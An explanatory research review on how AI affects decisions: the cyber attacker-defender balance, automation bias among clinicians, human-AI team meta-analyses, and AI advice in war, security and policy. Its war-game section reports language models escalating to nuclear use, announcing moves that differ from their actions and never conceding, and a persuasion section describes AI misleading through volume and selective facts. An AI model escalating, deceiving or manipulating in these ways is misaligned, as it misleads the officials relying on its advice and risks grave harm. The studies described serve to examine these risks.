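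One argument that AI will help attackers more than defenders is that defenders are slow to install patches. Murray and colleagues cite British government findings that criminals can usually exploit a flaw within a week of the patch's release, because the patch shows them where the flaw was. Four months later, about 10% of devices may still be unpatched. Attackers can also try a new tool without anyone's permission, whereas a hospital has to make sure that an update won't break anything. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders.

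Defenders have better access to the strongest hacking models, because the developers have restricted who can use them. AISI reports that defenders have used recent models to make significant advances in finding flaws. The number of flaws found in some critical software has risen by more than 1,000%, which also suggests progress. Defenders can repair a flaw once for everyone, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. AI can also help defenders notice an attack in progress. The insurer Chubb says that better detection through AI has contributed to a fall in the number of claims, but also that AI has made attacks faster and more sophisticated. The fall in claims could have other causes too, such as better backups.

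The time defenders have depends on the diffusion lag, which AISI puts at four to seven months for hacking. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw and the software's maker releases a patch the same day. By the time an open-weight model can find the same flaw four months later, about 90% of devices are safe. If the maker needs three months to write the patch, users have only one month to install it before the open-weight model can find the flaw. Publishing the patch also alerts criminals to the flaw, so people who install it quickly become safer, while those who delay are in more danger than before.

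For this reason, AI probably won't favour attackers everywhere or defenders everywhere. Large companies with security teams can use AI to find flaws and can install fixes quickly, while small companies often do neither. SaferAI estimates that as AI improves, successful ransomware attacks rise sharply for small companies but only modestly for large ones. The estimates come from a language model, but the reasoning is sound. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues similarly that countries cut off from the best models could lose defences as well as productivity.

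Defenders may well have the advantage in the long run, since the most widely used software has a limited number of serious flaws and each fix is permanent. Over the next year or two, the best place to look for an AI-driven rise in successful attacks is among small companies that are slow to install fixes. These companies are also the least likely to have insurance, so claims data would be among the last sources to show the rise.

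## Do professionals decide better with AI that is only partly reliable?

People can cause harm unintentionally by following bad advice from AI or ignoring good advice. On average, people perform better with AI than without it. But in studies that also test the AI alone, the person and the AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. Much of the most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where AI has improved clinicians' records more clearly than patients' health.

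### Two ways to misjudge advice

A doctor who consults AI has to decide in each case whether to believe it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) classifies cases by whether the person was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. A doctor can misjudge the advice by giving up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, or by keeping a wrong diagnosis when the AI's is correct.

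Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led one to reject it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because software flagged it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the software didn't flag it.

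A doctor who uses an AI will make fewer errors than the AI would alone only if she corrects more of its errors than she introduces by overriding its correct answers. She can do this even when the AI is more accurate than she is, as long as she is right in some of the cases where it is wrong and can tell which ones those are. Those cases are hard to identify because AI capability is uneven, so the AI may get a case wrong that looks simple to her.

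### How often do doctors accept wrong advice?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

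| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Copying every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have made a radiologist right 70% of the time. The rates in the table imply that the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time, so they would have done better by copying. The very experienced ones were right about 71% of the time, which is barely better than the fake AI alone.

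*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In summer 2025, each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

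Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The faulty recommendations appeared in only three of the six cases. If they didn't affect scores on the other three, this suggests an average loss of about 28 points per faulty case.

The course did not make physicians immune to the AI's errors, but the trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect the benefit that the other group got from correct advice. A separate study of 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline without AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice helped a great deal.

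### Good advice that clinicians ignore

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI advice on a much larger scale. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the medical record while the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red alert blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. Most users are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

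*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

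To test the tool's effect on patients' health, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records did find more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

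The effect on patients may have been weak partly because clinicians often didn't take the advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts judged 91.8% of the recommendations mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Yet clinicians fully followed just 19.5% of the recommendations, partly followed 57.3%, and ignored the rest.

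Of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice, the experts considered 716 unjustified. In at most 42 of these, clinicians accepted bad advice, so the great majority must have been failures to make full use of reasonable advice. Timing may partly explain these failures. During development, Penda found that clinicians were uncomfortable reversing a plan they had already explained to the patient.

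Health workers in Nigeria had worse advice to choose from. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patient visits at two clinics there. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which was which.

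The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases and said the AI helped them provide better care in 95%. The physicians saw little or no improvement, even though 64% of the original plans contained an error. The AI made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move testing and prescribing away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Accepting a third of the advice at random would leave the same proportion of bad advice, so rejecting most of it doesn't make the rest any safer.

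Senior doctors who only read the records of 59 selected patients found that the share of plans with errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after AI feedback. The physicians who had met those patients found a drop of 3.6 points, which could have been chance. The senior doctors may have understood long-term risks better, or AI may have made the plans look more thorough without making them much better for the patient. If the second explanation is right, Korom and colleagues' results from Kenya, which also come from records, may overstate the benefit there.

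### When patients ask a chatbot

Members of the public have the added problem of often not knowing which facts matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports an Oxford-led experiment in which 1,298 people read medical scenarios, tried to identify the condition and decided what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used one of three language models, and the control group used any other source they liked.

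| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either task. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons: users didn't know what to tell the model, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice, which users couldn't tell apart.

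The models in that experiment, including GPT-4o, are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may be easier to use, but at least one of the problems persists. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on conversations in which a patient reveals symptoms gradually. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with instructions that explained the task. Many patients would not notice that the model had failed to ask a question that a doctor would ask.

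Doctors, too, can fail to benefit from a capable model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, though the model performed well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement in patient-care tasks.

### What hundreds of experiments show

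*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older AI that did not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so that tests with different scales can be compared.

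| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, which is a useful improvement. But on average, people working with AI in these experiments did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

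The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the pattern is real. The size of the loss is less certain. The second row for 2026 uses only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It also compares each pair with whichever performer scored higher in that experiment. Some of those performers probably scored higher by luck, which makes the pair look worse than it would against a performer chosen in advance. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

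Results also varied greatly between experiments. According to MIT Sloan, the 2024 analysis found that combinations of people and AI worked best in creative work and in tasks where people were better than AI. AutoAnalysis finds the largest improvements over people alone where AI was better than the people. These findings are compatible because a strong AI can help a weak doctor a lot even if the doctor adds little to what the AI achieves alone.

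### Why better AI can make human review less useful

In an invented example, AI decides 1,000 cases and a person reviews each decision. At first the AI is right 90% of the time. The reviewer catches half of its errors and overrides 2% of its correct answers. A later AI is right 98% of the time, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees errors, catches only 20% of them.

| Invented example, 1,000 cases | AI is right 90% of the time | AI is right 98% of the time |
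|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI alone | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 50 | 4 |
| Correct answers the reviewer spoils | 18 | About 20 |
| Errors left after review | 68 | About 36 |

With the weaker AI, review removes about a third of the errors. With the stronger one, it almost doubles them.

At 98% accuracy, the reviewer makes the results worse mainly because there are now 980 correct answers to spoil and only 20 errors to catch. A reviewer who spoils 2% of correct answers breaks even by catching 18% of the errors when the AI is 90% accurate, but would have to catch 98% of them when it is 98% accurate. Inattention matters less, because even if the reviewer still caught half the errors at 98% accuracy, the final answers would contain about 30 errors, compared with 20 from the AI alone.

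Removing the reviewer isn't always right, because some errors do more harm than others. If each error the reviewer catches would have harmed a patient ten times as much as each error the reviewer adds, catching four errors prevents more harm than adding 20 causes.

People also delegate more to better AI. With ten times as many cases, the reviewed system makes about 356 errors, five times as many as before, even though its error rate has fallen from 6.8% to 3.6%. If people used to decide the other 9,000 cases themselves and got 10% wrong, total errors have still fallen, from 968 to 356. If nobody used to make those decisions, as when a patient asks a chatbot about a symptom she would once have ignored, both the additional errors and the benefits of the correct answers are new.

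As an AI becomes more accurate, its remaining errors are harder to notice. Someone who reviews 20 cases a day encounters about two AI errors a day at 90% accuracy, but only about two per working week at 98%. In a random sample of 200 cases, an auditor would expect to find about 20 errors by the first AI and four by the second, too few to show clearly where the second AI goes wrong.

Professionals who rely on the same AI are also more likely to make the same mistakes. Ten doctors who work independently will usually make different mistakes, whereas ten who rely on one model may all mistreat the same kind of patient. A second AI helps only if it fails in different cases. Two models that are each right 98% of the time would both be wrong in four cases out of 10,000 if their errors were independent, and in 200 if they always failed together. People can share AI's errors too, since human and machine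 judgements may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

### How realistic is the example?

The invented catch rates are close to what Dratsch and colleagues observed. Their radiologists gave the correct rating between 20% and 46% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the assumption that people spoil only 2% of correct answers looks optimistic, because the same radiologists gave a wrong rating for almost a fifth of the mammograms with a correct suggestion. Rating a mammogram on a scale leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no decision, so 2% may be possible in other tasks, but the Kenyan results also suggest that people often reject good advice.

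The assumption that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves has weaker support. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger AI less often and so miss chances to improve on it. This is consistent with a decline in the share of errors caught, but doesn't establish the example's fall from 50% to 20%. In the trials with deliberately faulty advice, 30% to 50% of the later or optional suggestions were wrong, far more than most organisations would tolerate in a working product. Reviewers may be less alert than those participants were when an AI fails only once in 50 cases.

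The combined experiments support the view that human review can make performance worse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that in the 2024 analysis, human involvement often reduced performance when AI was already better than people. But most laboratory tasks have a clear answer and provide all the facts needed to reach it. In a clinic, a person may know something that isn't in the record, which makes human review more valuable there than these experiments suggest.

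Anyone who forecasts decision errors for the years before AGI therefore needs to estimate AI's accuracy and three things that can't be derived from a benchmark score: how many decisions people hand over to AI, how many of its errors they catch, and how many correct answers they change to wrong ones.

### Loss of skill

People who stop practising a skill may get worse at it. This matters when the AI is unavailable, and also when it is wrong, because a reviewer needs the skill to recognise the error.

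The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that detects adenomas, according to The Hospitalist. Doctors then did colonoscopies with or without AI at random. The Decoder reports that the researchers compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, some before its introduction and some after.

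Doctors working without AI detected adenomas in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the absolute drop. At the central estimate, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in six more patients out of every 100.

This result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. The study randomized which examinations used AI, not which doctors became used to it, so the before-and-after comparison could reflect other changes at the centres. The drop was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are vulnerable, but centres with unusually good results in one period often do less well in the next anyway.

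AI may also teach professionals to avoid errors. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it, which suggests that they had learned to avoid the errors it flagged. Part of the fall may have come from clinicians filling in forms more completely, because missing vital signs such as temperature or blood pressure set off red alerts.

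The difference between the two studies may come from who does the work first. In Kenya, clinicians wrote their own notes and plans, and the AI commented on them. During a colonoscopy, AI can point out a growth before the doctor has found it, so the doctor gets less practice at searching. No trial has compared the two arrangements directly in these settings, so this is only a plausible explanation.

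### What makes people and AI work better together?

A warning about doubtful advice can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

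The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The three rating models also had a fairly easy task, because researchers had added the errors and there was no reason to expect the models to make the same ones. The models might give a green light to an error that ChatGPT makes on its own if they tend to make it too.

AutoAnalysis finds larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI explained its answers, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. These findings can both be true if explanations make people accept more advice, both right and wrong, which raises average performance as long as most of the advice is right.

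How often the AI interrupts also matters. Penda's first version of AI Consult waited for clinicians to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The later version checked every visit automatically, but early tests produced so many red alerts that Penda had to change its criteria to issue fewer, so that clinicians wouldn't ignore them. Korom and colleagues found a larger effect once Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

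People may need practice at judging AI as well as at their own job. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 analysis, argues that researchers should test how people learn to work with AI, including through feedback. If reviewers find out the next day which of their overrides were mistakes, they can adjust. Without that feedback, they may keep overruling correct answers for years. To protect doctors' own skills, experts quoted by The Decoder recommend that doctors regularly work without AI and that their performance be monitored.

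The most promising change is to divide the work instead of having a person check everything. AutoAnalysis finds that combining people and AI gave better results, relative to both people alone and the better of person or AI alone, when they handled different parts of a task. This pattern comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them could explain it, but the invented example also favours dividing the work. Suppose a warning system flags 100 of the 1,000 cases decided by the 98% accurate AI, including 15 of its 20 errors. A reviewer who checks only those cases, catches half the errors and spoils 2% of the 85 correct answers would leave about 14 errors in total. That is fewer than the 20 the AI makes alone and the 36 left when a tired reviewer checks everything, but it depends on the warning system recognising most of the AI's errors.

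## How does AI advice affect decisions about war, security and policy?

A government using AI advice to decide how to respond to a blockade has few comparable cases to learn from, and it may never find out whether another choice would have worked better. Its opponent adapts to whatever it does, and some losses, such as those from a nuclear attack, are permanent. A hospital that adopts AI, by contrast, can compare thousands of patients and soon learn whether its doctors are deciding better.

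Evidence about how AI advice affects decisions on war, security and policy comes mostly from two kinds of experiment. In simulated crises, language models escalate readily and seldom back down, though the rules of the simulations partly explain this. In experiments with people, American military cadets accepted wrong AI advice less often than members of the public did, but probably not because they knew more about AI. Neither kind of experiment shows what a head of government would do with AI advice in a real crisis.

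Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that the American military used its Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran, getting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before that war, 20 people using Maven had performed about as well as the targeting team of more than 2,000 used in the invasion of Iraq. AI can make this work faster, but its speed doesn't show that commanders choose better targets, or that AI would help a president decide whether to attack.

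### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Forecasting tournaments, where people or AI systems give probabilities for real events, often use the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two advisers forecast whether each of 100 border incidents will lead to war, and one incident does. The first adviser gives every incident a 1% chance and scores 0.0099. The second gives the dangerous incident a 30% chance and the others 1%, and scores 0.0050.

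The second adviser's warning might have prevented a war, yet it improves that adviser's average score by less than 0.005. The first adviser could make up the difference by forecasting elections slightly better. A good tournament score is therefore evidence of general skill, but only weak evidence that an adviser would recognise the one incident that could lead to war.

Opponents make an AI system's past accuracy an even less reliable guide to its future accuracy. If they know which system a government consults, they can test the same system to find situations it misjudges, then create one of those situations.

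### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large simulations. In each run, eight copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

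No model significantly de-escalated over the 14 days in any of the three situations. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but about 7% of those by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. This suggests that safety training can greatly reduce extreme choices but doesn't always eliminate them.

The study's escalation scores are harder to interpret. A nuclear attack adds 60 points and an act of posturing adds 4, while a peaceful gesture subtracts only 2. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged nearly 10 points without a single violent action. More worryingly, some runs' scores jumped by more than 50% in one turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when this would happen.

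Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer game between two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move, announces what it will do, and then chooses an action, which can differ from the announcement. Both sides choose at the same time. The models played 21 games, nine open-ended and 12 with a deadline.

| Model | Open-ended games won against other models | Deadline games won against other models | Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear level | All-out nuclear war |
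|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. That figure may be too high because it seems to count every choice at or above that level, including one that only threatens a larger attack. The accidents in the table come from a rule that occasionally replaces a model's choice with a more extreme one.

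The game also offered eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender. No model ever chose any of them, though losing models sometimes fought less hard.

One game shows how an adviser can correctly describe an opponent's habits but still mispredict its next move. For 18 turns, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint, sometimes doing much less than it had announced. On the final turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a large conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a major nuclear campaign, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out war.

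### What the games leave out

Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action usually gains territory, and a side that gains enough territory wins. Nuclear strikes weaken the forces on both sides, but the number of people who survive doesn't decide the winner. A model may therefore escalate simply because doing so helps it win.

The instructions pushed the models in the same direction by describing one leader as worried about looking weak and the other as having a high tolerance for risk. Some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude quoted when it decided to threaten a strategic nuclear attack. Only models played, so the results can't show whether people would have behaved differently under the same rules.

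Payne replies that instructions can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because models with the same instructions behaved very differently. In one scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly to threatening strategic nuclear attack, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show how often any of them would recommend using nuclear weapons outside the game.

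Payne describes a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario. Those models are now several generations old.

A broader objection is that officials would ask AI for advice rather than let it make the decisions, and that they would have other advisers and could ignore a reckless suggestion. Rivera and colleagues answer that leaders facing too much information may come to rely on AI and carry out its proposals with little thought, which would effectively leave the AI in charge. Payne accepts that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, but expects them to have a growing role in selecting targets and assessing escalation.

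Those replies are good reasons to study the models, but they don't answer the objection. Telling a model to win a territorial contest is very different from asking it to list the risks of a blockade. A game between models also can't measure how often officials would follow a model's advice, because that depends on people.

The effect of deadlines is more likely to carry over to advice. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model but won three quarters of the games with a deadline, where it also escalated much further. Payne cautions that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. If advice changes in the same way, an aide who adds "we have until midnight" to a question could get a more aggressive recommendation. Asking again without the deadline would be an easy way to check for this.

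### Who follows wrong advice?

Militaries have made fatal mistakes both by relying on automated systems and by overruling them. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that military practice had favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, according to Kahn and colleagues.

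Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

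After receiving AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the strongest. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more recognise its limits.

But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the AI was often right. The estimate for people with the strongest background in AI is also uncertain, because few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. People who had done badly in the practice rounds provide better evidence that knowledge helps. Their accuracy in using AI advice rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

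Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

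The cadets' greater knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference, because AI background didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training helped. The timing could matter too, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because they count participants as following advice only if the participants change their answers. Someone who had already answered correctly before the AI agreed could therefore count as rejecting its advice.

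The study reports excluding trials where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, but the trial count suggests otherwise. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of those rounds, there should be about 524 trials before any exclusions, and the analysis has 516. The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice is more trustworthy, though spotting an enemy plane in ten seconds is very different from deciding whether to start a war.

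### Why a persuasive adviser may be wrong

AI may also influence decisions by arguing better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

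The AI's advantage seems to come from giving more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, experts could match it after coaching. This fits earlier large experiments, cited in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), in which the amount of factual detail mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the listener, although another study found that tailoring helped a lot.

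More information can make an adviser more persuasive without making it more accurate. Suppose a human adviser makes five claims, an AI makes 20, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true. If errors are independent, the chance that every claim is true is 77% for the human and 36% for the AI. A minister who has time to check three claims from each will probably find no errors in either.

An adviser can also mislead without making a false claim. If five facts favour a proposed treaty and five count against it, an adviser who mentions only the five in favour will sound well informed. *Artificial Influence* (2023) adds that AI can write many replies and choose the one most likely to persuade, and that it has no reputation to protect as a person does. A human adviser who misled a minister might never work in government again.

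The experiments tested persuasion in text conversations, not advice to officials, who may have staff to check claims and reasons to distrust a confident argument. Still, the result suggests that officials could reduce the persuasive advantage of sheer volume by limiting the length of AI briefings and requiring the strongest case for each option.

### If AI stays at its present level, or passes experts within a year

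The effect of better AI depends on whether it improves in crises as well as in routine work. Suppose officials make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 50 of them in crises, and would get 70% right without AI. Suppose also that today's AI is right 70% of the time in routine cases but 50% of the time in crises, and that its errors are independent of theirs. Officials accept the AI's answer 30% of the time when it disagrees with them.

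Suppose that AI, if it passes expert level, is right in 90% of routine cases, and that officials accept its answer in 80% of disagreements. Both figures are invented.

| Invented example | Errors in 950 routine decisions | Errors in 50 crises |
|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 285 | 15 |
| AI stays at its present level | 285 | 18 |
| AI passes experts in routine cases only | 133 | 23 |
| AI passes experts in crises too | 133 | 7 |

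In the third row, total errors fall by almost half, from 300 to 156, but errors in crises rise by about half. If a mistake in a crisis does 100 times as much damage as a routine one, officials would do better without the AI. In the last row, they would be much better off with it.

Some evidence supports the assumption that officials would accept more advice from better AI, but the size of the assumed increase, from 30% to 80%, is a guess. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

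AI could become expert in routine work and still perform poorly in crises, though this is also an inference. The failed prediction on the last turn of Payne's game makes it plausible, but one game with an older model can't establish it. Experts might misjudge the same crises, since they have just as few past cases to learn from. An AI that outperforms experts on every available test could still be in the third row, and officials would have little way of knowing.

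If AI stayed at its present level for years, researchers would have time to repeat these experiments with serving officers and real advisory tasks. Officials could learn where a particular model fails, but opponents could too, so a long period without progress might not make the advice safer. These are inferences, because no study has followed a government's use of one model for years.

Such studies may come too late if AI surpasses experts within a year, as the earliest AGI forecasts allow. Officials would then probably be relying on models that nobody had tested with people in a simulated crisis. The cadets took their survey in May 2025, and the results appeared a year later. Payne published his results in February 2026, and by September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

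Rival governments would probably get similar AI soon afterwards, and the effect would be even harder to predict. When Claude played against itself in Payne's simulation, nuclear weapons were first used on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted all 40 turns. One such game per model is too few to show whether expert AI on both sides would calm a crisis or speed it up.

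## What mistakes follow from planning on the wrong timeline?

A government that expects AGI in 2045 may have no working safeguards if AGI arrives in 2028, while one that expects it in 2028 may rush through laws that don't suit the AI of 2045. Either government could avoid relying on a single date by taking easy precautions now and deciding in advance what evidence would justify more burdensome ones. This works only if the evidence comes in time and people act on it, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a warning can easily come late.

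### What each mistake costs

Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass layoffs would leave workers unprotected when they most need help. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and a country isn't ready, the consequences could also include dangerous abilities released without safeguards, chaotic regulation and a loss of ground to better-prepared countries. In biology, safeguards timed to experts' forecasts of AI's virology skills would already have come years late.

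Preparing too early wastes money and can do harm. Startups may not be able to afford the lawyers that a complicated law requires, while a large AI company can. Rules against open-weight models could concentrate power in a few companies, and badly drafted restrictions could take useful tools away from people who defend computer networks. Some research would never happen, and nobody can count the discoveries it would have produced.

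Slowing down also puts companies at a competitive disadvantage. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Early decisions can also be hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, where early technical choices persisted even after their risks became clear. They see this as a reason to build in safety from the start, but a badly designed safety rule could persist in the same way.

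Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument for giving extra weight to short timelines. If AGI comes early and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If preparation starts in the 2020s and AGI doesn't come until 2050, governments will still have gained useful experts, tests and monitoring systems. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Rachel Steratore, a co-author of the study, said in November that now is the time to prepare.

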